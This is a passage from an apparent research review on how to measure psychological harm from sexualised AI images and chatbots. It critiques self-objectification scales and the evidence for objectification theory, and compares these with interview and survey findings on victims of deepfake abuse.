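Wollast and colleagues tested the surveillance and shame scales on 611 women from Belgium, the United Kingdom and the United States, and on another 738 from Belgium, Israel and Thailand. Most were students. Neither sample showed full scalar invariance. In the second sample, the researchers dropped three shame questions that worked differently in Thailand, then exempted nine of the remaining thirteen questions from the last step. They accepted partial invariance in both samples, but there is reason for caution because the comparative fit index, a measure of how well the model fits the data, fell by .019 and .017 at the metric step, more than their limit of .015. Another measure of fit, RMSEA, stayed within the limit.

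Thai women also reported less surveillance than Belgian and Israeli women but more shame. This is surprising because the theory holds that surveillance leads to shame, but it is weak evidence either way, since few questions were comparable and the Thai answers about shame were inconsistent. The researchers did not run these tests on the ranking questionnaire because they treated it as a single score. Thai women had the lowest average on it, −5.41, but its list omits skin tone, which is central to beauty standards in much of Asia. An evaluator should not use these scales to rank countries by how much harm a chatbot or image generator has done there. Comparing exposed and unexposed women within one country is safer.

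Comparisons between women and men have similar problems. The ranking questionnaire counts strength as competence, but a young man may rank it first because he wants to look strong. His answer then lowers his self-objectification score by nine points instead of raising it by nine, a difference of 18 on a scale from −25 to +25. A scale designed for men asks about attributes such as the size of the upper arms and penis, but it cannot be used to compare them with women. Several studies have also failed to confirm that the surveillance scale works the same way for women and men.

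The 2017 scale did better, passing all three steps when Hu and colleagues tested it on 137 women and 138 men in Britain, all heterosexual. Women took an observer's perspective more than men did, with a medium-sized difference (*d* = 0.61), but the sexes did not differ significantly in treating the body as the self. On the two older scales, women still scored higher after the researchers adjusted for age and for objectifying experiences in the past year. Hu and colleagues suspect that those scales are biased, but the difference could also be real, because the adjustment left out earlier experiences and that year fell during the pandemic.

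Less is known about sexual minorities. Other researchers have confirmed the 2017 scale's division into two groups of questions among transgender and nonbinary people. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Drive for Muscularity Scale*, gay and bisexual men in Brazil answered both groups of questions consistently, with omegas of .91 and .85. This supports using the scale within this group but does not show that their scores are comparable with heterosexual men's.

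The surveillance scale has a youth version, which researchers have validated with adolescent boys and girls. Lang and Ye tested the 2017 scale only on women aged 18 to 35 and call for a study of girls. *Online Interpersonal Sexual Objectification Experiences and Teenage Girls' Self-Objectification* (Lin, Li and Jiang, 2022) surveyed university students aged 18 to 23, despite the "Teenage Girls" in its title. The youth version of the surveillance scale is therefore the better starting point for studying school pupils whose classmates have made fake nudes of them.

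### Counting objectifying experiences

A measure of self-objectification does not show what caused it, so researchers also need to measure exposure. They usually use the Interpersonal Sexual Objectification Scale, which Kozee and colleagues published in 2007. Respondents rate how often they have had each of fifteen experiences in the past year, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always). Eleven items cover evaluation of the body, such as stares, whistles and sexual remarks, and four cover unwanted advances, such as groping.

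Some researchers average the answers and others add them up. Cary's students averaged 2.38, while Lang and Ye report a total of 22.35, which is an average of only 1.49. Hollett, Rogers and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Body Gaze as a Marker of Sexual Objectification* that the scale measures how often others gaze at someone, but not whether she enjoyed, tolerated or invited it.

None of its questions mentions the internet, so researchers have developed online scales. The Chinese psychologist Luo and colleagues published a six-question scale in 2019. Lin and colleagues give one of its questions as an example, which asks how often someone has evaluated the participant's size or appearance in her online photo album. The scale's alpha was .83 in their study. Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) apparently used the same six questions in *Association between physical activity and online sexual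 objectification experience* and obtained an alpha of .88. Cary criticises Luo's scale for covering only evaluation of the body and for asking about a site popular only in China.

Cary's own scale has 21 questions, also about the past year. Eleven concern unwanted sexual messages and comments, four concern insults about appearance or sexuality, and six concern seeing other women objectified. Cary developed it with 218 American women students and confirmed its structure with another 680. Alpha is .88 or higher for the first two groups of questions and .87 for the third.

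Cary had to drop a question about how often the participant felt that someone was evaluating her appearance online, because it did not clearly belong to any group of questions. Her explanation is that a woman can notice a stare in the street but cannot see who is looking at her pictures. The dropped question was the one closest to the objectifying gaze, which is where the theory begins.

### Which questions register AI output

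Cary's scale measures exposure to fabricated images only indirectly. If a man uses an AI tool to make a nude image from a woman's photograph, posts it and gets comments, she can report sexual remarks about her body. If he shares it in a private group and she never finds out, she will answer "never". If he sends it to her, one question covers unwanted nude pictures "of someone else", but it is unclear how she should answer when the face is hers and the body is a performer's.

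The closest match is a question about another person posting "sexual personal information" online. Its wording does not specify whose information, and Cary's analysis groups it with the questions about seeing other women objectified. A woman who answered it about a fake of herself would therefore be scored as having seen other women objectified rather than as having been objectified herself.

Another problem with counting frequency is that the scale can rate occasional pornographic pop-ups as a greater exposure than a fake image. A woman who has found one fake image might answer "rarely" to that question, which scores 2 instead of 1 and raises her average over the 21 questions by 1/21, or about 0.05. Someone who sometimes sees pornographic pop-ups scores 3 on another question, which raises her average by twice as much.

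Suitable questionnaires are easier to find for viewers. Cary's scale measures unintended exposure to pornographic content in social media feeds, email or advertisements, which would include AI-made pictures. But the answers would not distinguish these from photographs, and the scale would miss images people sought out. It would also miss a virtual influencer in a bikini, unless viewers regarded her as pornographic or read sexual comments under her pictures. Hu and colleagues adapted a checklist to measure how often people had witnessed objectifying events in the media, such as catcalls and sexual remarks. It can be used with men too, but it covers how people treat others more than how pictures present them.

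Cary's scale may or may not count a chatbot's remark, depending on the question. Some of its questions about sexual messages do not name a sender, so a user could report a chatbot's unexpected question about her sexual experience. The questions about insults specify "another person", which excludes chatbots. A user who asked for sexual messages would not report them as unwanted, and the scale has no questions about how that user treats the persona.

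Researchers can rewrite existing questions to cover a new source of objectification. *When a partner objectifies other women* changed the 2007 scale to ask how a participant's partner behaves towards other women, and the alpha was .85 on both occasions. A high alpha does not prove that the new questions measure what they should, so researchers would also need to interview people about the wording and test the scale on a second sample, as Cary did. Questions for depicted people should ask whether a fake image exists, who has seen it and how often she thinks someone she meets may have seen it. The possible answers must include "I don't know". Questions for chatbot users should ask separately about remarks by people and by AI systems, and whether the user wanted them. Depicted people also need measures of trauma, safety and reputation, which none of these scales provides.

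The table below matches the existing instruments to the groups and periods they suit best.

| Instrument | Link it measures | Groups it suits | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Objectification Questionnaire, ranking version | Self-objectification | Women viewers, for comparison with older studies | Lasting tendency; poor at showing change |
| Self-Objectification Questionnaire, rating version | Self-objectification | Women who view sexualised images or alter their own; report the two averages separately | Lasting tendency; repeat after months |
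| Body surveillance scale | Checking one's appearance | Women viewers and women who alter their own image; youth version for adolescents | Lasting habit; repeat after months |
| Body shame scale | Shame, mainly about weight, size and exercise | Women viewers and women who alter their own image; likely to miss shame about a fake image | Lasting tendency; repeat after months |
| Self-Objectification Beliefs and Behaviors Scale | Self-objectification | Adults in all four groups, especially where a study compares women and men | Lasting tendency; repeat after weeks or months |
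| Interpersonal Sexual Objectification Scale | Objectification by other people, mainly offline | All adults, to account for experiences unrelated to AI | Past year |
| Cary's online scale | Online objectification, direct and witnessed | Women viewers; depicted women only with added questions | Past year |
| Checklist of witnessed events | Objectification of others in the media | Viewers of both sexes | Past year |
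| Three-item state scale | Temporary self-objectification | Viewers, people who alter their own image, and chatbot users | Minutes after exposure |
| "I am" sentences | Temporary attention to one's body | Viewers and people who alter their own image, in experiments | Minutes after exposure |

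## Checking the evidence for each step from exposure to mental illness

Suppose researchers find that women who see many sexualised AI images check their appearance more than other women. To call this psychological harm, they need evidence that the images caused the checking and that the checking contributes to mental illness. Psychologists have studied both links for decades, mostly for magazines, television, video games and unwanted attention from men. They have good evidence for some of the steps in objectification theory and surprisingly little for others.

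### From sexualised media to self-objectification

*Sexualizing Media Use and Self-Objectification* (Karsay, Knoll and Matthes, 2017) pooled the results of 50 independent studies with 15,100 participants. The more sexualising media people used or saw, the more they self-objectified, with an average correlation of .19 (95 per cent confidence interval .15 to .23). Media exposure accounted for less than 4 per cent of the differences between people in self-objectification. In an experiment with two equal groups, though, a correlation of this size would mean that the average person who saw sexualised material self-objectified more than about 65 per cent of those who did not.

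Roughly half the studies were experiments, and the rest were one-time surveys. In the experiments, researchers showed participants sexualised photographs or music videos, or had them play a video game as a sexualised character. Because participants were randomly assigned to what they saw or played, these studies can show that the material caused the difference between groups. Their average effect was almost the same as that of the surveys, but it applies only to the minutes after exposure.

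Some experiments that Karsay and colleagues accepted had a weak comparison group, which saw pictures without people. If one group sees women in bikinis and the other sees landscapes, the first group might think about bodies just because they saw women, sexualised or not. An experiment on AI images should compare sexualised and non-sexualised pictures of the same invented women.

The surveys also leave doubt about whether sexualised content is responsible for self-objectification. Objectification theory predicts that use of pornography, music videos and fashion magazines should be more strongly linked to self-objectification than media use in general. In the surveys, general media use, such as total time on social networks, predicted it about as well. That could be because heavy users of any medium probably see more sexualised material too, and because many surveys measured media use crudely.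 Even so, a survey that linked self-objectification to hours spent with an image generator would not show that the sexual content was responsible.

The effect was stronger for online media than for television, and strongest for video games. Karsay and colleagues suggest that people can half-watch television but have to pay attention to a game, in which they may also control an idealised body. This is plausible but not well established. The video game result comes from four experiments with 329 participants in total, and Karsay and colleagues tested ten study characteristics. With that many tests, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

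The 50 samples showed no difference between the sexes in how strongly media affected self-objectification. *Self-objectification is (Still) gendered*, a meta-analysis of 78 studies, found that women self-objectified more than men (*d* = 0.35). The two findings are compatible, since women could start from a higher level and still react to media no more strongly. The evidence on men is limited, however, because only four of the 50 samples consisted entirely of men. Three of those were surveys, and the one experiment, with 140 men, found almost no effect. A researcher who expects sexualised AI images of men to make male viewers self-objectify would therefore be relying mostly on correlations.

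Few of the studies covered pornography, although it is the closest match to much sexualised AI output. The literature search ended in June 2016, years before AI image generators came into common use. The average participant was about 20 years old. Only two samples came from Asia, and none came from Africa or Latin America.

### Following media users over time

To find out whether exposure causes lasting self-objectification, researchers can survey the same people repeatedly. Karsay and colleagues found only three samples of this kind, and the results are mixed:

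- Among 226 North American students, watching sexualising television predicted later self-objectification in both sexes, but it predicted later body surveillance only in men.
- Among 1,132 European adolescents, sexually explicit material online predicted later surveillance only in boys, while social networks predicted it only in girls.
- Among 1,041 other European adolescents, magazines and music television predicted self-objectification through the adoption of media beauty ideals, but social networks did not predict it.

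The meta-analysis found no significant difference between these studies and the one-time surveys. But with so few samples the estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect over time could be close to zero.

The direction of the effect is also unclear. Karsay and colleagues pooled mostly simple correlations, which do not adjust for how much people self-objectified at the start. If girls who already check their appearance a lot use social networks more in January, their January use will correlate with their checking in June even if the networks have no effect. *The impact of appearance-focussed social media and self-objectification on mood* (Jones, Pasternak and Heerey, 2026) cites research in which people with a stronger tendency to self-objectify spent more time on social media. The effect may run both ways, since comparing their bodies with others' may lead people to self-objectify more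 and then look for more comparisons.

Surveys of personal encounters have the same problem. *Technology-Facilitated Sexual Harassment Against Women and Psychological Dysfunction* found that women who report more sexual harassment online also report more body surveillance. But women who monitor their appearance closely may also notice or remember more harassment.

### From self-objectification to shame, eating disorders and depression

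Correlations are higher for the next step, between self-objectification and both body shame and body dissatisfaction. *Testing body-related components of objectification theory* (Saunders, Nutter and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 318 papers and found moderate correlations for both outcomes among adults in general, young people, and sexual and gender minorities.

In *Self-Objectification and Disordered Eating*, Schaefer and Thompson (2018) calculated an average correlation of .39 between the two across 53 studies, all of them one-time surveys. This corresponds to about 15 per cent of the differences between people in disordered eating. The correlation was weaker among heterosexual men and in African American samples, so an evaluator should not assume the average applies to everyone. The correlation also depends on the kind of eating problem. In a more recent one-time survey, *Association between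 self-objectification and emotional eating among female college students*, the correlation with emotional eating was only .11.

Overlap between questionnaires may account for part of these links. Kilpela, Calogero and colleagues (2019), in *Self-objectification and eating disorder pathology in an ethnically diverse sample of adult women*, point out that the standard surveillance and shame scales both include questions about worry over appearance. Someone who worries a lot will therefore score high on both, even if neither surveillance nor shame causes the other.

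Kilpela and colleagues tested whether shame is a mediator between surveillance and eating disorder symptoms, meaning that surveillance produces the symptoms through shame. They surveyed 320 women aged 18 to 70 three times, at the start of the study, after three months and after six months. They used the standard body shame scale and a second scale on which women report how often they want to hide or disappear when they imagine looking at themselves in a mirror.

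At each time point taken alone, the results fitted the theory very well. In the first survey, women who scored one point higher on surveillance scored about 0.8 points higher on eating disorder symptoms. The researchers split this difference into a direct part and two parts that ran through shame. Each of the latter is the link from surveillance to shame multiplied by the link from shame to symptoms:

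0.17 (direct) + 0.33 × 1.06 (wish to hide) + 0.79 × 0.36 (standard shame scale) ≈ 0.80

Nearly four fifths of the link appeared to run through shame. But this calculation assumes that surveillance comes before shame and shame before the symptoms. The same correlations could arise if women with eating disorders became ashamed and then started checking their bodies.

The three surveys together allowed a stricter test:

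shame at three months = *a* × surveillance at the start + *c* × shame at the start + other influences

If surveillance causes shame, *a* should be positive, but it was not significantly different from zero for either shame scale. Women who were ashamed at the start were usually still ashamed three months later, and how much they had watched themselves did not help predict their later shame. The evidence that shame leads to eating disorder symptoms was somewhat stronger. The wish to hide at three months predicted symptoms at six months, after adjustment for earlier symptoms, but scores on the standard shame scale did not.

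Kilpela and colleagues describe two earlier tests of this kind. One followed students for about a month while they applied to join sororities, and the other followed sorority members for eight weeks during a programme to improve body image. In both, surveillance again did not predict later shame. Three such results are hard to dismiss, although only about 30 per cent of the nearly 1,100 women who began the 2019 study finished it, and the other two studies were small and short.

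Two good explanations would leave the theory intact. First, surveillance might lead to shame within minutes, so surveys three months apart would miss the effect. Kilpela and colleagues cite a study that questioned college women several times a day for two weeks and found that surveillance came shortly before dissatisfaction with their bodies. Second, if most women learn to feel ashamed of their bodies as girls, surveillance might have had its effect long before a study of adults begins.

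One-time surveys also compare different people, whereas the theory describes changes within one person, as Giles, Rabinowicz and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *An examination of the direct and indirect effect of self-objectification*. Women who watch themselves a lot could be more ashamed than other women even if none of these women feels worse on days when she watches herself more.

There is some longitudinal evidence for depression among adolescents. *Self-Objectification and Adolescent Depressive Symptoms* reports a three-wave study in which self-objectification predicted later depressive symptoms through body shame and self-disgust. Self-disgust is not part of the 1997 chain. The researchers say the order of shame and self-disgust still needs testing, and they call for studies that measure all the main variables repeatedly. Until such studies are done, earlier depression or shame could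 explain some of the result.

Reviews sometimes describe such findings too confidently. Marano, Napolitano and colleagues (2025), in *The Body as a Battlefield*, write that objectification processes "consistently forecast" surveillance, shame and attempts to restrict food or compensate for eating. "Forecast" suggests that one comes before the other, but the three tests of surveillance and shame did not find this. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The psychological mechanism of Self-objectification*, cite figures according to which about 40 per cent of people "with self-objectification" are at risk of an eating disorder and about 20 per cent are prone to depression. Self-objectification is a matter of degree, so these percentages depend on the cutoff used to decide who has it. A court could not work out from either figure how many women an AI system had made ill.

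### Effects on thinking

Objectification theory also holds that watching oneself uses up attention. The swimsuit experiments are the best-known evidence for this, but their results are mixed. *Brains over beauty* (Zola and Engeln, 2023) reviewed four of them. In the original 1998 experiment, the drop in women's mathematics scores just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .056). A second study found no effect. In a third, women in swimsuits were slower on a colour-naming task. The fourth, a later study with Speedos, found an effect and was the only one that was probably large enough to detect one reliably.

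Zola and Engeln also describe seven experiments that used other methods, several of them involving personal encounters. In one, a man working for the researchers looked at women sexually while talking to them, and they then scored lower in mathematics than women he had not looked at sexually. In another, compliments on their appearance lowered participants' scores. But when women were photographed from the neck down, having a male rather than a female photographer had no overall effect on their attention or state self-objectification. Altogether, eight of the eleven experiments probably had too few participants. Small studies often miss real effects, and the effects they do find are more likely to be flukes.

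Mathematics tests have another disadvantage. A woman who is reminded of her sex may do worse, even if she is not thinking about her body, because she worries about confirming the stereotype that women are bad at mathematics.

Zola and Engeln designed their own experiment to avoid these problems. They registered their plan in advance so that they could not choose the most favourable analysis afterwards. They recruited 407 college women and randomly assigned them to three groups. All the women did sums in their heads, such as 46 plus 38, which require attention but no advanced mathematics. The researchers filmed the first group from the neck down during the task. They filmed the second group in the same way but also told these women that men would later evaluate the videos for a study of dating. They did not film the third group.

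State self-objectification rose moderately in both filmed groups, so expecting to be looked at can make women think of themselves as bodies. But the filmed women were as fast and accurate as the others, and their mood and body satisfaction were no worse. How much a woman self-objectified was also unrelated to how well she performed.

With about 136 women in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between two groups, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Harder tasks or a more intrusive encounter might also produce different results. Still, it is better evidence about attention than most of the earlier studies, and it does not support using lower test scores as a sign of objectification. In a 2023 study of online classes, students who had their cameras on but could not see themselves did worse in mathematics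 than students with cameras off. The groups did not differ in state self-objectification, so something else must have lowered the scores.

### Other explanations of self-objectification

Liu and colleagues argue that key stages of objectification theory lack causal evidence, including adopting society's standards, monitoring one's body and becoming dissatisfied with it. This is too sweeping for brief effects, since many experiments have raised state self-objectification by showing people sexualised material. The criticism is fair for the theory's account of lasting habits, which researchers can hardly test by experiment.

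Other psychologists have proposed different reasons why people self-objectify. Liu and colleagues discuss four theories:

| Theory | Why people self-objectify | Evidence for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror management theory | Women control how their bodies look in order to suppress reminders that humans are animals and will die | People self-objectified more after researchers aroused their fear of death | Men self-objectify too |
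| Power theory | People with little power attend to what others want and neglect their own needs | People with little power conform more | Powerful people also objectify themselves |
| System justification theory | People want to uphold the existing social order, including its beauty standards | Indian women who believe more strongly that white skin is beautiful monitor their skin colour more | In a recent study, self-objectification was unrelated to support for gender inequality |
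| Expectancy theory | People believe that good looks will bring them benefits | A programme that changed women's beliefs about these benefits reduced self-objectification | Women who value money highly do not always self-objectify more |

Some of the objections are weak. Liu and colleagues argue against terror management theory on the grounds that some men self-objectify, but this is an equal problem for objectification theory, which Fredrickson and Roberts wrote to explain women's experience. The objection to expectancy theory does not refute it, because money is only one of the benefits that good looks might bring. The theories are also compatible, since a woman could have learned to watch herself from being stared at for years and keep doing it because it benefits her.

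These theories predict that self-objectification can rise for reasons other than sexual content. According to power theory, an image that humiliates a woman might raise it even if the image is not sexual. According to expectancy theory, a fully clothed virtual influencer might also raise it if her looks appear to have brought her money and friends. A rise in self-objectification is therefore not enough to show that being treated as a sexual object caused it. Researchers would need comparison material that is equally humiliating or glamorous but not sexual.

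Liu and colleagues' explanation combines social pressure with differences between people. They argue that people with an unclear or unstable sense of who they are adopt beauty standards more readily, and that brooding about their appearance then turns a passing state into a habit. If they are right, the same AI image could have a lasting effect on one viewer and hardly any on another, and the average effect would not show this difference.

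### When self-objectification rises without a worse mood

Many experiments treat a rise in state self-objectification as the harmful outcome itself. The experiment with filmed women suggests that this is a mistake, and a study by Jones and colleagues gives further reason for doubt. They showed 323 people, nearly all young women, 20 short TikTok videos each. Some videos promoted thinness ("thinspiration") or a thin, muscular body ("fitspiration"). Others were body-positive, showing a variety of bodies and encouraging viewers to accept their own. The rest showed subjects such as cute animals or someone pouring cement. After each video, participants rated their good and bad feelings from 0 to 100 and answered three questions about what it had made them think of.

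Thinspiration, fitspiration and body-positive videos all raised state self-objectification above its level for the neutral animal videos. Thinspiration had the largest effect, followed by body-positive videos. Thinspiration and fitspiration also worsened mood, but no more so when participants self-objectified more. With body-positive videos, more self-objectification went with a better mood. Each extra point on the self-objectification scale went with about 6.5 more points of good feeling than it did for the neutral videos.

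The way Jones and colleagues scored state self-objectification partly explains this surprising result. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much a video made them think about things they liked about their bodies, things they disliked, and their skills and talents:

score = (liked features + disliked features) / 2 − skills and talents

A woman who thinks only about features she likes scores (5 + 1) / 2 − 1 = 2, and so does a woman who thinks only about features she dislikes, with (1 + 5) / 2 − 1 = 2. The score measures attention to appearance, whether pleasant or distressing. This agrees with the theory's definition, but an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether someone is suffering.

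Other state measures have the opposite problem of including distress in their definition of self-objectification. *The Effect of body Positive Social Media on Young Women* describes one that adds questions about body shame to questions about surveillance. A rise in that score may well indicate distress, but it cannot be evidence that self-objectification causes shame, because shame is already part of the score.

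Mood can also affect the score. In *Empowerment or Pressure?*, Krizova, Kvardova and Machackova (2026) asked young women, most of them Czech, to look at ten body-positive Instagram posts. One group saw text with pictures of women's bodies, and the other saw the same text alone. Women who were in a worse mood beforehand reported more state surveillance afterwards (a correlation of .34). If one group happened to include more unhappy women and the experimenter had not measured mood first, the experimenter could mistake the effect of mood for an effect of the images.

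The pictures of bodies made no significant difference to state self-objectification, but they could still be harmful. Both groups read about bodies, so self-objectification may have risen in both, and the results were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the pictures. On the main measure, a ten-sentence version of the "I am" task, about half of the women did not mention their appearance, and scores on the task correlated at only .14 with those on the surveillance scale. Krizova and colleagues did not measure mood again afterwards, so their experiment cannot show whether the posts made anyone feel worse.

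Self-objectification may still be harmful. Jones and colleagues found that women with a strong, lasting tendency to self-objectify felt worse than other women after watching thinspiration. A brief rise in self-objectification may be harmless or even pleasant, while the lasting habit makes people more vulnerable.

### Which links to rely on

AI researchers can most safely rely on the link between sexualised images and a brief rise in self-objectification among women. If they randomly assign women to see either sexualised AI images or comparable non-sexual ones, and the first group scores higher on self-objectification, they can reasonably conclude that the sexual content caused the difference. To call this harm, they also need to measure distress separately, such as anxiety or low mood, before and after the women see the images.

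The evidence is too mixed to assume that media has a lasting effect. To test for one, a study would have to measure the same people's habits over months or years, starting before the exposure if possible. Surveillance, shame and disordered eating often occur together, so a higher surveillance score can help identify people who may already be struggling, but it does not reliably predict that shame or an eating disorder will follow. The evidence for a path to depression is promising in adolescents but needs better tests. Lower performance on mental tasks should not count as evidence of objectification.

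It may be tempting to connect the links by multiplying the published correlations. Combining .19 for media and self-objectification with .39 for self-objectification and disordered eating gives:

0.19 × 0.39 ≈ 0.07

This would suggest that sexualised media explain about half a per cent of the differences in disordered eating. The figure would be correct only if both links were entirely causal and media affected eating in no other way. Many of the studies behind the first correlation also recorded a state that may last minutes, while the second correlation comes from surveys that mostly asked about lasting habits. Multiplying the two assumes that the passing state turns into the habit, which is the step with the least evidence.

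## Measuring harm to people depicted without consent

To see how much of the harm to depicted people objectification theory covers, researchers can compare its predictions with those people's own accounts. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian adults who had experienced sexualised deepfake abuse and ten who had committed it. The abuse could mean making an image, sharing it or only threatening to do so.

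The interviews took place by video call in June 2024 and lasted 48 minutes on average. Eleven of the 15 victims were women. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same interviews, reports that a recruitment company invited people on its database and 33 replied that they qualified. The interviews cannot show how common each harm is, because the group was small and made up of volunteers, and the people in the worst state may not have come forward. But they show what a questionnaire needs to cover.

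### Shame and self-monitoring

Shame is the harm that most obviously matches the theory. One woman, whom Flynn and colleagues call Stella, reported shame, embarrassment and low self-esteem, as well as depression and heavy drinking. She also felt that people were judging her, which is close to the observer's view that Fredrickson and Roberts described.

The women's accounts fit the theory less closely than they first appear to. In the theory, a woman feels ashamed because her body falls short of a standard of appearance. Stella felt partly responsible for what a man had done to her. Another woman, Kim, was embarrassed because her mother had started getting messages about the images. In the passages quoted, neither woman mentions dissatisfaction with her body.

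Flynn and colleagues use "self-monitoring" to describe sharing fewer photographs, leaving social media and group chats, or withdrawing from other people. This differs from body surveillance, since someone who stops posting pictures of herself might check her looks less. Her surveillance score could fall after the abuse, and an evaluator might mistake this for recovery.

Objectification theory fits best where victims expect to be looked at. Kim said that even being in a room with people could make her anxious. A woman who has been depicted has more reason than most to imagine that others are looking at her as a sexual object. The interviews did not measure self-objectification, so it is still unknown whether she then comes to see herself mainly as a body.

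Finding depression or eating disorders in victims does not confirm that the theory's earlier steps occurred. *Technology‐Facilitated Sexual Abuse and Exploitation of Children Is Everyone's Problem*, a review for healthcare workers, lists disordered eating among the lasting problems of children abused through technology, along with post-traumatic stress, self-harm and poor sleep. Trauma could cause the eating problems without the children monitoring their own appearance. The review adds that children recognisable in deepfakes may suffer the same trauma as children in real images.

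### Harms the theory does not predict

Several victims were worn down by having to prove that an image was fake. Stella dreaded explaining to a male police officer that the woman in the pictures was not her. The man who made them had sent them to her and insisted that they did show her, and that nobody else would know. Flynn and colleagues regard this burden as distinctive of deepfakes. They base the comparison on published research about real intimate images, so asking victims of both kinds of abuse the same questions would be a firmer test. Objectification theory does not predict the burden, since a woman can be sure about her own body and still be exhausted by persuading others. Proof may not restore her reputation either, because in experiments that Flynn and colleagues cite, some people continued to rely on deepfakes after learning that they were fake.

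Victims also feared that the image would come back. "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out," Kim said. Another woman, Ashanti, pointed out that someone could find the image in 20 years and use it against her. Deleting every copy would not entirely remove the danger, because anyone with an ordinary photograph of her can make a new image. One of the perpetrators had found a tool through Google and uploaded a picture.

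This fear makes a single event chronic, which is when objectification theory would predict lasting harm. But these women were afraid of exposure, and the theory is about how people see their own bodies. Flynn and colleagues instead use the idea of continuous traumatic stress, which other psychologists developed for people living with political violence. On this view, constant vigilance is a reasonable response to ongoing danger.

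A victim's reputation can be damaged without the victim knowing. Someone set up a fake page in Taylor's name on OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual pictures. One of her managers followed the page and thought it was her side hustle. Taylor found out and could correct him, but an employer who rejects an applicant because of a fake image will probably never mention it. The applicant would then sincerely answer that the image had not affected her career. John, one of the perpetrators, said that he and others had not expected the image to "come back to her anyway". If they were right, a questionnaire would show no distress, even if other people were already treating her differently.

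The theory does cover part of the fear for physical safety, because Fredrickson and Roberts included anxiety about sexual attention turning into assault. Ashanti worried that men who believed the images would think her sexually available and act on it. Kim, by contrast, received threats that someone would come to her workplace and kill her mother, which would frighten anyone, however they saw their own body.

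Sexualised images are often only one part of a campaign of abuse. *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'* (Delaney, 2026) describes eight months of abuse against Caitlin Roper, an Australian activist whose organisation had campaigned against video games with rape content. Her attackers made a pornographic deepfake video of her and used Grok to undress her in images. They also made pictures of her being tortured and murdered, sent death threats, and published her home address and those of her colleagues. No questionnaire could establish how much of her fear came from the sexual images. A study with many participants could come closer if it recorded threats, stalking and published addresses separately, and compared people who had experienced them with people who had only found a sexual image of themselves.

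### Watching a body that is not one's own

When a depicted woman answers the body surveillance scale, "how I look" could mean her own body, the body in the image, or how she looks to people who believe the image shows her real body. How much the two bodies differ depends on how the image was made. A "nudify" app starts with a clothed photograph and invents the body under the clothes, so the pose and build are roughly hers. A face swap puts her face on a performer's body, which may look nothing like her own.

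If a woman depicted in a fake image compares her real body with the fake one, objectification theory could apply almost as written. If the fake body is slimmer, for example, it works as a standard of appearance with her own face on it, and she may feel ashamed of falling short.

A woman depicted without consent might search for her name online every night and study her colleagues' expressions for signs that they have seen the image. She would be intensely preoccupied with how other people see her, but her body surveillance score might not rise because she is not checking her body.

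Some people may also change their hair or clothes so that nobody recognises them. Fear of recognition is common among victims of real child abuse images, according to *Technology‐Facilitated Sexual Abuse and Exploitation of Children Is Everyone's Problem*. The surveillance scale would probably register these efforts because they involve a lot of thought about appearance, even though their aim is to avoid being looked at.

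One victim, Poppy, said the pictures showed "something of me that wasn't me". She may well have kept her own view of her body while knowing that others now had a different one. If so, she was not self-objectifying. Her experience may be better described as metadehumanisation, the sense of being seen by others as less than fully human, which needs its own questions to measure.

Researchers can reduce the confusion by asking a depicted person who she thinks may have seen the image, how often she compares her body with the one in it, and whether she has changed her appearance to avoid recognition. They should also ask whether the image was a face swap or a photograph of her altered to make her look undressed. The performer whose body appears in a face swap would need different questions, because viewers looked at her body and thought it was somebody else's.

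### Prevalence and severity

A survey led by RMIT University in Melbourne asked more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States about AI-generated image-based abuse. It counted using AI to make or alter an intimate image of someone without their consent, sharing such an image, and threatening to release one. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7 per cent had experienced at least one of these since turning 18. The rate was 10.2 per cent among men and 3.8 per cent among women. Almost 87 per cent of those affected reported some impact on their health, relationships, work or finances. Women reported worse reactions than men, including more fear for their safety and more effects on their mental and physical health.

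The higher rate among men contrasts with estimates, cited by Flynn and colleagues, that women make up about 99 per cent of the people in pornographic deepfake videos online. But a count of videos includes the same actresses and singers many times, while a survey counts each victim once and includes threats and images that never reached a public site. Blackmailers who threaten to send a fake nude picture to a man's family could account for some of the men's higher rate. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) describes a study of Australian teenagers that found a similar pattern. Girls experienced more online sexual abuse overall, but boys were more likely to be targets when it involved AI.

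If the RMIT-led survey asked about equal numbers of men and women, men made up 73 per cent of those affected:

10.2 / (10.2 + 3.8) ≈ 0.73

The figure of 87 per cent therefore mostly describes men. Even if every affected woman had reported an impact, about 82 per cent of affected men would still have done so. The figure is also a poor measure of severity, because someone who felt uneasy for a week counts the same as someone who left her job. The percentages for men and women could therefore be almost the same even if the women suffered far more.

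For this reason, researchers need to measure prevalence and severity separately and combine them only afterwards:

average harm in a group = share affected × average severity among those affected

At the rates above, the average harm is the same for both sexes if affected women are harmed 10.2 / 3.8 ≈ 2.7 times as severely as affected men. If the ratio is higher, women bear more harm in total even though fewer of them are affected. An evaluator would direct most help to men if they considered only prevalence, but might overlook men if they considered only the worst cases.

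Both parts of the calculation, prevalence and average severity, depend on people knowing about the image. Nicola Henry, who led the survey, says in The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026) that the true scale may be greater because some victims never find out. If platforms started notifying people, measured prevalence would rise even with no increase in abuse. Average severity might fall, because victims who found out through blackmail or gossip would make up a smaller share of those counted.

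Google paid for the research, and RMIT University's project page, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, lists the company's trust and safety researchers as collaborators. Google's involvement does not appear to have softened the findings, since Henry used them to call for technology companies to do more to prevent abuse.

### Why estimates range from 2 to 36 per cent

Other surveys give very different figures. Steel (2026) reported the highest in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, a survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these, 36.3 per cent said someone had made a sexualised AI image of them without consent, and 33.2 per cent said someone had shared one. The table compares this result with five others.

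| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-country survey cited by Döring and Le | Respondents in ten countries | AI-generated intimate images | 2.2% |
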